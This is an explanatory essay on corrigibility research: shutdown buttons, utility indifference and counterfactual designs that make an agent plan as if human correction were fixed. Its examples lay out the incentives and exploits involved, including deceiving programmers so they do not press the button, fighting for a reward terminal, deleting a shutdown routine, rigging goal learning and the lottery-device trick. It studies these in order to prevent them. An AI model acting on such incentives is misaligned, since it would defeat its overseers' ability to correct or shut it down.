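# Can an agent coherently treat as fixed a future event that it can influence?

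## What it means for an agent to treat a future event as fixed

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to achieve some goal. Much of the theory concerns agents capable enough to notice that humans might correct them or switch them off, and to influence whether that happens. One family of designs makes such an agent plan as if a particular future event, typically a human pressing a button, were settled whatever the agent does, although the agent could in fact cause or prevent it. Researchers have worked on these designs since about 2010, mostly in small mathematical models. Whether an agent can coherently leave its own influence out of its plans is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one.

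Stuart Armstrong's *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives perhaps the plainest case. An AI must maximise one of two goals, u or v, but does not know which. Humans have written the answer on a piece of paper, which the AI will read in an hour. Whatever is on the paper at that moment is the AI's true goal, however it got there. The AI can look at the paper early, and it can also rewrite or replace it. Armstrong expects that it will generally change what is written, because one of the two goals will be easier to achieve.

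That prediction follows from ordinary expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the most the AI could achieve is worth 10 under u and 100 under v, and it thinks the paper is equally likely to name either. Leaving the paper alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Writing "v" on it is worth 100, less the trouble of writing. The comparison depends on how the designers scaled the two goals against each other, but unless the scaling happens to make them exactly equal, the AI will favor one of them. The AI was instructed to pursue whatever goal the paper names in an hour, and writing "v" is the easiest way to do well by that instruction, so it has made no mistake. But the humans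 wanted it to pursue u if the paper would have named u without its interference, and likewise for v.

### Why the agent has a reason to interfere

Most of the literature uses a button instead of the paper. In Jessica Taylor's version, from *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a human may press the button at one particular time. If the human presses it, the agent should from then on maximise one utility function, say one that rewards shutting down. Otherwise it should maximise another, say one that rewards making paperclips. The button adds a complication, because humans decide whether to press it partly by watching the agent. An agent that wants the button left unpressed can therefore behave well for show, as well as jam the mechanism.

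Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out when such an agent will interfere. An agent is corrigible, in their sense, if it tolerates or assists outside correction. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets utility from its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, in which case it shuts down and gets a constant, c.

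Some made-up numbers show how this goes wrong. Let c be the agent's utility if the button is pressed. Suppose its best ordinary action has utility 10 if the button is not pressed, and a press has a 50% chance. Suppose deceiving the programmers lowers the unpressed utility to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. The ordinary action then has expected utility 5 + 0.5c and deception has 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent prefers deception whenever c is below 7.75. Now suppose another action also lowers the unpressed utility to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%. Its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, so the agent prefers it to the ordinary action whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that for any manipulative action of these kinds, there is a value of c low enough, or high enough, to make the agent prefer it. A high c is arguably more alarming, because an agent that would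 gain utility from shutdown but cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

The agent leaves the button alone if the designers choose c between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025 if manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1. The designers would also have to know in advance how much the agent can achieve by normal operation, and that amount can change. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery has a great deal to lose from being switched off.

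An agent has the same motive whenever its reward depends on something it can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert door and later serves drinks, earning a reward for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. Humans check one guest in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. Even with these checks, they calculate that a robot that gives everybody a wristband expects a reward of 99/100 per guest, compared with 149/300 for a robot that gives them only to guests who look old enough.

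*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that reads its reward function from an input terminal, so that humans can improve the function over time. The agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use its actuators to type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000. The gap between the rewards for these two options has no natural limit. Holtman argues that with stakes this high, the agent would start a fight for the terminal even if it gave itself a 1% chance of winning.

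Neither forbidding the interference nor punishing it looks promising for a very capable agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, observes that if programmers add a shutdown routine to an agent that still wants only paperclips and can edit its own code, the agent has reason to delete the routine. According to Soares and colleagues, penalties work little better, since an agent penalized for deception has reason to look for ways of shaping its programmers' beliefs that the definition of deception misses. Designers would like an agent that has no reason to interfere. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already pursued this aim for an agent that humans can blow up at the first sign of defection. One way to remove the reason to interfere is to make the agent plan as if the press (or the paper, or the terminal signal) were out of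 its control.

### Setting an event and learning that it happened

Treating an event as settled can mean two different things, and a small example separates them. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Take three variables in a row:

action → human intention → button

The agent acts, and the human sees the result and forms an intention, which mostly determines what happens to the button. A second arrow, straight from the action to the button, would represent the agent jamming or seizing it. Armstrong draws the paper example similarly, with arrows from the present paper and the AI's action to the paper in an hour, and from there to the AI's goal.

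Suppose the agent has made some errors and can either report or hide them. The human will intend to press the button with probability 0.6 if the agent reports them and 0.1 if it hides them. A human who intends to press the button succeeds with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't intend to press it does so by accident with probability 0.1. These assumptions give the following probabilities.

| | Agent reports its errors | Agent hides its errors |
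|---|---|---|
| Human intends to press | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Button goes down | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Human intended to press, once one learns that the button went down | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Human intends to press, under do(button down) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Button goes down, under do(button down) | 1 | 1 |

Learning that the button went down is evidence that the human meant to press it, so the probability of the intention rises from 0.60 to 0.93. Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(button down), instead sets the variable from outside. It removes the arrows that lead into the variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Because the human no longer causes the press, the press gives no evidence about the human's intention, and the probability of the intention stays at 0.60.

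Finding out that an event happens differs from making it happen only where the event has causes in the model. Holtman introduces counterfactual models with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. He then draws a second model in which the red die has a six on every side. Nothing in that game influences the red die, so finding out that it shows six and making it show six imply the same probabilities for the green die. The button does have causes, because humans press it for reasons. Under do(button not down), the agent that reported its errors is in a world where there is a 0.60 probability that the human wants to press the button, but it stays up regardless. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong calls such worlds "somewhat odd" because the humans in them would be trying again, looking for other ways to shut the AI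 down, or panicking at the failure.

Ordinary speech allows both ways of reasoning. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) imagines one person telling another that jumping would kill them. The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they jumped, there would be a safety net. Neither claim seems false, because the first speaker holds fixed the lack of a net while the second holds fixed the lack of a death wish. The do-operator matches the first speaker's reasoning, since it keeps the circumstances before the jump as they are and changes only the jump. An agent's designer has to choose what the agent holds fixed, and agents that hold different things fixed will plan differently.

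### Certainty, influence and interest

An agent has influence on an event if the event's probability differs between actions that the agent could take. In the second row of the table, the button goes down with probability 0.58 after one action and 0.18 after the other, so the agent has a good deal of influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the absence of influence by comparing policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They call an event unriggable if, after any history of observations and actions, its expected value is the same under every policy.

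The two columns agree in the last row of the table. In the altered model, no action affects the button, and the event is *counterfactually fixed*, meaning that the designers have set it by hand in the model the agent plans with. They can set a probability instead of an outcome. In Armstrong's example in *translation counterfactual*, the button has a 1/2 probability of going down, and the agent then does something that raises it to 3/4. An agent for which the probability is fixed still weighs its two possible goals at 1/2 each, even though the real button is now more likely to go down.

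"The agent treats the press as fixed" is easily taken to mean that the agent is certain of the press, that it cannot affect the press, or that it does not care about affecting it. These are different claims, and certainty and lack of influence can each occur without the other. An agent that has resolved to push the button itself may be certain that the button will go down, even though it has as much influence over the press as it could have. The same agent has no influence over a coin tossed in another city, but it is uncertain how the coin will land. Certainty rules out influence only when the probability of the event is 1 whatever the agent does, which is what do(button down) produces inside the model.

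An agent can have complete influence over an event and no interest in using it. Suppose the agent that collects c on shutdown has c set at exactly 10, the value of its best ordinary action. It can still cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, and may know this, but it gains nothing by doing so, even if the deception carries no penalty. Researchers call this property indifference. Under Holtman's definition for a planning model, the agent is indifferent to a variable if replacing the rule governing that variable with any other rule would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. The definition doesn't require the agent to think the variable is certain or beyond its influence.

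Part of the reason people confuse these claims is that they can lead to identical behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is sure a coin will land tails with an agent that has no such belief but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. The first will bet on tails at any odds. So will the second, because if the coin lands heads the bet makes no difference to it. Anyone who saw only the bets could not tell a strange belief from a strange set of preferences. (Their proof assumes that the agent has no influence on the event, so it does not carry over automatically to a button the agent can reach.)

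This leaves three questions about the designs. Can a rational agent plan with a model that treats as fixed an event the agent could change? How does the model's construction make the agent assign its own actions no influence over that event? And if a design depends on the agent not knowing that it has this influence, could anyone keep a very capable agent from knowing?

There are four competing views. The first is that the agent has no false beliefs, because it treats the event as fixed only when scoring its plans, not in its beliefs about the world. The second is that a superintelligent agent would discover its influence over the event, so it is unsafe to rely on a design that works only if the agent doesn't. The third is that the agent is consistent but acts badly, for instance by accepting bets that it should expect to lose. The fourth is that the agent should be designed to have no actual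 influence over the event in the cases that count towards its score. For example, a question-answering system could earn a score only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it.

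## Why the agent gives its own actions no influence on the event

Suppose humans will choose one of two goals for an agent, u or v. An ordinary agent then values a plan at

P(humans choose u | plan) × E[u | humans choose u, plan] + P(humans choose v | plan) × E[v | humans choose v, plan]

P stands for a probability, E for an average, and the bar for "given". So E[u | humans choose u, plan] is the average value of u over the cases in which the agent follows the plan and the humans choose u. The two probabilities weight the averages, and the agent has a motive to interfere because it can change these weights. To remove the motive, designers have to make the weights independent of the plan, which all three main constructions do. But the plan also appears inside the averages, where it helps determine which cases count as ones in which the humans chose u, and the constructions differ a great deal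 on this point.

A lottery that Armstrong describes in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* brings out the difference. An AI holds a ticket that wins with probability 0.1. Humans are equally likely to choose u or v if the AI leaves them alone, but it could make them choose either. If the ticket wins, the AI waits for the humans' choice and then spends the money on raising the value of the chosen goal to 1. If the ticket loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. Leaving the humans alone is therefore worth

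0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.325

(The post at one point gives a larger figure for v's share of this sum, which a commenter corrected to 0.275.)

An ordinary maximiser can do better by making the humans choose v, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A more devious plan, making the humans choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses, does equally well. It yields u at 1 with probability 0.1 and v at 0.5 with probability 0.9, so it is also worth 0.55. An ordinary maximiser gains nothing from the added complication, but one of the three constructions makes the devious plan enormously attractive.

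### A die that sometimes works the button

The agent should pursue u if the button stays up and v if it goes down. Taylor's version of the causal counterfactual adds a hidden three-sided die to the button. With a tiny probability ε, the die shows a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up even if somebody pushes it. With the same probability, the die shows b, and a mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the die is blank, and the button moves only if somebody pushes it. The agent can see the button but never the die. Its utility is q × u when the die shows a, (1 − q) × v when it shows b, and zero when it is blank, where the designers choose q between 0 and 1.

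The expected utility of a plan is therefore

q × P(a | plan) × E[u | a, plan] + (1 − q) × P(b | plan) × E[v | b, plan]

The agent has no influence on the die, so both probabilities equal ε whatever it plans. When the die shows a, the button stays up regardless of its usual causes, which is just what do(button up) means. The sum becomes

ε × ( q × E[u | do(button up), plan] + (1 − q) × E[v | do(button down), plan] )

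The weights no longer depend on the agent's plan, although the averages still do. Within those averages the plan cannot affect the button, because the agent's utility counts only cases where a mechanism has overridden both the human's push and the agent's meddling. The factor ε multiplies everything, so it doesn't change which plan is best, and designers can make it small enough that the mechanisms hardly ever act.

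Utility earned in such rare cases can govern what the agent does the rest of the time because the agent can't tell the cases apart. If it sees that the button is up after the time for pressing has passed, it can rule out b. If the die was blank, nothing the agent does will affect its utility, and if the die showed a, only u matters. So it pursues u, including in all the ordinary cases where the die was blank and nobody pressed the button. If it sees the button down, the same reasoning leads it to pursue v. Before it has seen the button, it works towards the average of the two goals, weighted by q. Taylor expects it to gather resources in the meantime and put off important decisions until it knows which goal it has.

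The agent's actions do not change the weight q, whatever its value, and q need not match the real odds of a press. When q is close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for the button staying up, but it keeps the original odds when q equals the real probability that the button stays up.

Armstrong and O'Rourke state the idea in general form. They replace the event that the agent could influence with two stand-in events that it can't, one for "pressed" and one for "not pressed". The stand-in for "pressed" must never be more probable than the lowest probability of a real press that any policy could bring about, and likewise for "not pressed". This condition makes the agent respond to the real button. Once a press is certain under every policy, the stand-in for "not pressed" must have probability zero, so only the goal for a press still counts. They prove that an agent of this kind then pursues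 that goal. (They also require that each stand-in be independent of the reward attached to it, and that the agent never be able to rule out both.)

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's wristband example, random identity checks by humans serve the same purpose as the die. A human who checks a guest corrects the wristband, so the robot's own decision doesn't affect what that guest ends up wearing. Only checked guests count towards the reward for serving drinks. They calculate that the robot will then give wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough, instead of to everybody.

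On the lottery, the causal counterfactual with q = 0.5 assigns the devious plan

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325

leaving aside the common factor ε. If a mechanism makes the choice u, the ticket still wins only one time in ten, so u is worth 0.1. If a mechanism makes the choice v, v is worth 0.55. The AI gets 0.325 from leaving the humans alone too, so it gains nothing from the plan, and if the plan costs it even a little effort then it will not bother.

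This works only if the agent can't influence the die. An agent that could load the die would want to, since it gets utility only from a and b. Armstrong's own version, in *The best value indifference method so far*, uses low-probability quantum events partly for this reason. The designers have replaced an event that the agent can influence with one that they hope it can't. Taylor thinks the construction fails even if the agent can't influence the die, because the agent would accept bad bets and would try to stop people from resisting when the button doesn't work.

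### Keeping the old odds

A simpler approach does without the die and just fixes the weights at the agent's first estimate of how likely the humans are to choose each goal. Armstrong's catalogue *All the indifference designs* calls this the "evidential" counterfactual, though *fixed-probability counterfactual* describes it better. In the lottery, a plan's value is

0.5 × E[u | humans choose u, plan] + 0.5 × E[v | humans choose v, plan]

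Fixing the probabilities removes the crude motive to interfere. Suppose the AI makes it 99% likely that the humans choose v, regardless of the ticket. An ordinary maximiser would value this at nearly 0.55. An agent with fixed probabilities values it at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325, the same as leaving the humans alone, because it still gives v a weight of one half.

The devious plan gets around this. If the humans choose u only when the ticket wins, then every case in which they choose u is a case in which the AI has won, and u is worth 1 in all of them. The cases in which they choose v are all losses, where v is worth 0.5. So the plan's value is

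0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is far more than the AI can really expect. The real chance that the humans choose u has fallen to 0.1, but the formula still gives those cases a weight of 0.5. In effect, the AI acts as if its ticket had an even chance of winning.

Even with a ticket that wins one time in a million, the AI can tie the choice of u to the win, and it will still act as if it had an even chance of winning. *The best value indifference method so far* credits the problem to Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. It is known in the literature as an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

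Fallenstein's example concerns the design that Soares and colleagues had examined. In that design, the agent gets u if nobody presses the shutdown button. If somebody does, it gets v plus a correction that makes its average utility after a press equal to the average value of u without one. The agent's average utility is then E[u | no press, plan] whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses the plan that maximises this quantity. Now suppose it buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button then goes unpressed only if the ticket has won, so the agent values the plan as though winning were certain. It will therefore carry out the plan even though the ticket will almost always lose and the device will shut it down.

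An agent can use any source of chance in this way. Suppose it receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random, can make one object from each, and can press a button that switches its goal from paperclips to staples. If it presses the button only when it gets 10 units, it averages 10 objects when making staples and 5 when making paperclips. With both weights fixed at one half, the agent values this policy at 7.5 objects. But it makes 5.5 objects on average, whatever it does with the button.

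Although the plan no longer appears in the weights, it still appears in the conditions. The agent cannot change how much the u cases count, but it can still choose which cases become u cases, so it chooses the lucky ones. Armstrong compares this to evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news to learn that one had taken. Critics say the theory therefore recommends managing the news. The do-operator prevents this because setting the humans' choice to u gives no information about the ticket, just as setting the button down gave no information about what the human intended.

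### What the humans would have chosen

The default-policy counterfactual sorts the cases in another way. The designers pick a default policy, written ∅, such as doing nothing. The agent then pursues whichever goal the humans would have chosen if it had followed the default. Armstrong calls this stratification, and the formula for the "stratified expectation" of a plan is

P(humans choose u | ∅) × E[u | plan, humans would choose u under ∅] + P(humans choose v | ∅) × E[v | plan, humans would choose v under ∅]

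Both the weights and the sorting now refer to the default, so the plan can't change either. It affects only the values of u and v.

*Simplified explanation of stratification* works through the calculation for the paper that names the AI's goal. The AI first assumes that it does nothing and that the paper names u in an hour. It works out what this implies about everything that does not depend on its action, such as what is written on the paper now. It then keeps those facts, puts its real plan back in, and calculates how much u the plan achieves. If the plan is to write "v" on the paper, the paper will name v in an hour, but the AI still scores the plan by u in these cases. Overwriting the paper gains it nothing and may reduce the u it achieves, since its future self will read "v" and pursue the wrong goal.

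This loss shows up in the lottery. Take the cases in which the humans would have chosen u under the default. The devious plan leaves u worth 1 if the ticket wins and 0 if it loses, so its average is still 0.1. In the cases where the humans would have chosen v, a winning ticket now makes them choose u, and the AI's future self spends the money on u. That leaves v at 0.5 when it could have been 1, and v is also at 0.5 when the ticket loses. The value of the plan is

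0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

So the AI would rather leave the humans alone, by a margin of 0.025. Armstrong's post says that the AI would be indifferent to the humans' actual choice if it could control what its future self does. It has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism by which humans choose, but it does want to find out what they would have chosen. (He adds that it isn't reflectively stable, which means that it would choose to change its own way of deciding.)

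Armstrong also considers an action that raises u to 1 outright, with v at 0.5, while the chance of the humans choosing u falls to 0.1 for unrelated reasons. As under the devious plan, the humans choose u one time in ten, u is worth 1 when they do, and v is worth 0.5 when they don't, but this time the AI has made a real improvement. The table compares both with the crude plan of making v almost certain.

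| How the agent values plans | Leave the humans alone | Make v almost certain | Have humans choose u only if the ticket wins | Raise u to 1 outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 0.325 | about 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fixed-probability counterfactual | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Default-policy counterfactual | 0.325 | about 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

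An agent with fixed probabilities cannot distinguish making u valuable from arranging for humans to choose u when it is already valuable, but causal and default-policy agents can. The causal agent gains nothing from forcing the humans' choice, while the default-policy agent expects to lose by doing so.

"Indifference" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the default-policy construction achieves. *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* gives another example, in which the default is worth 0 and an action that swaps the values of the two goals is worth 1. Armstrong finds the agent's preference for that action sensible, because it amounts to waiting until the humans' choice is clear and then pursuing the chosen goal, but it doesn't fit the idea of an agent that has no preference either way.

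A more serious difficulty arises when the event is a shutdown command. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Taylor pointed out that if the default is to do nothing, the probability of shutdown under the default is close to zero, because humans would presumably not shut down an idle AI. She then imagined that the humans might be either patient or impatient, and that only impatient ones would shut down an idle AI. The AI would try to work out which kind it was dealing with, and would ignore the shutdown command except as evidence about that. Armstrong agreed that his design would behave this way. Similarly, in his later explanation, the AI respects humans' new decision if they would have changed their minds anyway, but carries on with the old one if they changed their minds because they saw it behaving badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the causal counterfactual where humans need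 actual control over the agent.

Changing the default changes the result. In *Stratified learning and action*, Armstrong suggests that the default could be a policy of obsessively studying human values. The agent would then pursue the values it would have arrived at if it had done nothing but study them. It need not carry out the default. If the default involved dissecting people to learn their preferences, and people would clearly object, the agent would leave them unharmed and estimate what the dissection would have found. Armstrong and O'Rourke's default for the wristband robot is to ask every guest for identification, even at the bar, where this results in it handing out drinks at random. Following that policy would earn the robot an expected reward of −1. When the policy is used only as a default, the robot instead estimates whether a guest would have a wristband if it always asked for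 identification, which depends only on the guest's age. The robot that maximises the resulting reward serves the guests it believes are old enough.

### Learning a goal without steering it

An agent that doesn't know its goal has to learn it, so designers must let its estimate of the goal change, but they want it to change for the right reasons. Armstrong has two standards for this. A learning process, like an event, is unriggable if no policy changes its expected outcome. The stronger standard is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that its outcome depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't affect.

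An agent can influence which goal it ends up with without making any goal more likely. Suppose a household robot will either tidy or cook, and a human will decide which later in the day. The robot thinks the two are equally likely. Instead of waiting, it flips a coin to choose its goal. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the robot hasn't rigged the choice. It may well prefer the coin, since it can start work at once. But the human's decision no longer affects the robot's goal, and half the time the robot will pursue the wrong one.

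*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more striking example. A coin flip will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. Normally the agent gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the flip it can invert its reward so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, "white should win" and "black should win" each have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose to invert its reward, because deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning.

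The same weakness affects one of Armstrong's attempts to repair the fixed-probability counterfactual. In *The best value indifference method so far*, he has the agent track how far each action shifts the odds between the goals, then blend the goals to cancel the shift. Under the devious plan, the AI would now pursue u if the ticket wins, and a mixture of 4/9 u and 5/9 v if it loses. The expected weight on u is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, as it was at the start, and the AI no longer acts as if it could win lotteries. But the plan is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (5/9 × 0.5) = 0.35, which still beats 0.325, because the AI has put extra weight on u when both goals would have been equally rewarding, and extra weight on v when only v is worth anything. Armstrong acknowledges that the method deals with rigging and not with influence in general, and says that extending it to influence leads to the default-policy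 counterfactual.

In a comment on the same post, after first misclassifying the other two constructions, he says that the causal counterfactual is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, and that the fixed-probability counterfactual is neither.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because an agent that is learning a fact cannot expect the evidence to shift its confidence in a particular direction. If it expected to become more confident of u, it should be more confident already. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is a set of possible worlds and an uninfluenceable process that give the agent the same observations with the same probabilities, and the same expected reward function after every history. An agent maximising expected reward would therefore behave identically under either process.

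They illustrate the proof with a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor, and who will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will definitely say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks its career by picking a parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child gets even odds from both, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one the child asks.

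By the theorem, this last case has an uninfluenceable equivalent, but it is a peculiar one. In the world where both parents would say "banker", the child's true reward function has to be one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. Where both would say "doctor", the roles are reversed, and where they disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears the mother say "banker" doesn't know whether the father agrees, and the average of the two remaining possibilities is exactly the banker reward. But no one would have proposed these reward functions as an account of what the parents want. The theorem shows that the two standards are algebraically close, but not that an unriggable agent is learning something its designers care about. Unriggability is also fragile in this example. If the child learned from the mother's diary which answer she was likely to give, the odds from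 the two parents would no longer match, and the process would become riggable.

Worse, a riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either reward function, and the banker reward is worth 10 and the doctor reward 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child still asks the mother, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet it would have done better under either reward function by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to accept a certain loss by the standard of all of them, and that no relabelling does so for an unriggable process.

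### The banker and the doctor in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then train small agents on a version of the same problem, set on a 4 × 3 grid. From the starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. The agents learn by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method in which an agent estimates how much reward will follow from each move in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues run it 1,000 times for each set-up.

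Armstrong and colleagues compared two designs. The standard agent adopts as its goal the career named by the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent uses a default policy of walking east to the mother, so its goal is always the career she would have named. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
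|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know in advance what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent spends five turns going to hear her answer, because only hearing it will make "banker" its goal. The standard agent's behavior is worse in the second case, where it knows that both parents would say "doctor", a goal that yields little reward, and so avoids asking them. As long as it has asked nobody, money still gets half weight. In the third case, the process is unriggable, and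 the standard agent saves two turns by asking the father. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then scores −0.3 by the mother's standard, which lowers its average to 2.45.

These results follow from the rules of the grid, and one can check most of them by counting steps. The training shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the perverse policies without being shown them. The comparison can't show that the mother was the right parent to consult, because Armstrong and colleagues scored both agents by the goal that their chosen default picks out. They also acknowledge that a process humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

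### Different answers from the same graph

Designers of a default-policy agent also have to settle what *would* have happened, and a causal graph with probabilities does not always determine this. Armstrong found this problem in his own definition and described it in *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* using two abstract variables, which can be replaced by an agent and a human. Suppose the human chooses u with probability 3/4 if the agent does nothing, and v with probability 3/4 if the agent acts. The agent acts, and the human chooses v. The graph and these probabilities do not determine what the human would have chosen if the agent had done nothing.

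In one model that fits these probabilities, three quarters of humans choose u if the agent does nothing and v if it acts, and the other quarter do the reverse. A human who chose v after the agent acted must be in the first group, and so would certainly have chosen u if the agent had done nothing.

In another model, half of the humans choose u if the agent does nothing and v if it acts, a quarter always choose u, and a quarter always choose v. As before, the probability of u is 3/4 if the agent does nothing, and the probability of v is 3/4 if it acts. But now a human who chose v after the agent acted might be one who always chooses v. Humans whose choice depends on the agent are twice as common as those who always choose v, so the probability that this human would have chosen u if the agent had done nothing is only 2/3.

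After the human has asked for v, an agent with the first model will pursue u with complete confidence, while an agent with the second will give v a third of the weight. Experiments on what humans choose after each action could never show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same human choice both with and without the action. The causal counterfactual avoids this problem because it requires only the consequences of setting the button, which the graph determines.

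A commenter on Armstrong's post supplied Pearl's remedy, which is to make each variable a definite function of its causes and put all the chance into separate background variables. In the example, the background variable would represent which kind of human the agent is dealing with. Armstrong uses this form in his explanation of stratification, and it gives every counterfactual question a definite answer. But someone has to choose the functions, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their own definition depends on the specific world model, although some other models are equivalent for the agent and would work as well. Although the agent cannot influence what the humans would have chosen under the default, its designers can, by choosing between models that fit the data equally well.

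## The view that the agent believes nothing false

Someone who buys a refundable theatre ticket can choose a seat as if cancellation were impossible, without believing that it is. They may even think cancellation likely, because they have heard that the lead actor is ill. But if the theatre cancels the play, they get their money back whichever seat they chose, so their choice of seat matters only if the play goes ahead.

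On one view, an agent that treats a button press as fixed believes nothing false, because its designers have changed what counts towards its score without changing its beliefs. The agent can know that humans may press the button and that it could stop them, but it has nothing to gain by acting on this knowledge.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's 2010 paper on utility indifference was an early attempt to build an agent like this. In its example, humans have attached explosives to an AI and wired them to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, so that one result will almost certainly destroy the AI. Armstrong corrects the AI's utility function to account for this. Across all possible worlds with the same history up to the measurement, he calculates the AI's average utility after the safe result and after the dangerous one. He subtracts the second average from the first and adds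 the difference to the utility of every world with the dangerous result.

Suppose the AI plans to defect, and its average utility is 100 after the safe result and 4 after the dangerous one. The correction adds 96 to the utility of each dangerous world, so the average is 100 either way. If the dangerous result has a probability of 99%, an ordinary AI that leaves the explosives alone expects 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 4.96. It would give up 1 unit of utility to disable the explosives and get 99. The corrected AI expects 100 if it leaves the explosives alone and 99 if it disables them, so it leaves them alone.

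The AI needs no false belief for this. Armstrong's proof leaves its probabilities unchanged and shows that, until the measurement happens, the AI would make the same decisions whatever the probability of the dangerous result. The designers don't need to know how much the AI would gain by defecting, or even what defection would look like, because the correction uses the AI's own utilities. Since the correction adds the same 96 to the utility of every dangerous world, an AI that somehow survives the explosion still prefers better worlds to worse ones.

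Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement partly so that its probability would stay constant. He also worried that an AI might work out in advance that the safe result can't happen, and would then have to compute an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. Fallenstein's lottery device, which presses the button unless a ticket wins, is designed to create this situation. Once the ticket has lost, there are no worlds left in which the button isn't pressed.

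Armstrong and O'Rourke later used the same kind of compensation for an agent that has to change goals. In their example, a robot gives out wristbands at the door and later serves guests at the bar. When it moves to the bar, a corrective reward cancels whatever it stands to gain there from having given out extra wristbands. So at the door it gives them only to guests who look old enough, and at the bar it serves anyone wearing one. They point out that the robot would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, which is a weakness. Letting it keep a tiny share of the reward it gets after the change should make the correction more stable.

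### Acting as if a miracle had happened

Armstrong's later idea of "false thermodynamic miracles" pushes the gap between belief and behaviour as far as it will go. An AI is waiting for an "ON" signal to arrive along a wire. There is a minute chance, say 2^−100 or about 1 in 10^30, that random thermal motion in the wire will overwrite the signal. The AI gets a constant utility, C, if this doesn't happen, and its normal utility, u, if it does. The value of a plan is therefore

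P(no miracle) × C + P(miracle) × E[u | miracle, plan]

Since the AI can't influence the thermal motion, the plan appears only in the last term. The AI therefore chooses the plan that would be best if a miracle had happened, while knowing that almost certainly none has. C can be any number, because the AI gets C in the ordinary cases whatever it does. Even if C is high, the AI loses nothing in those cases by pursuing the minute chance of earning u.

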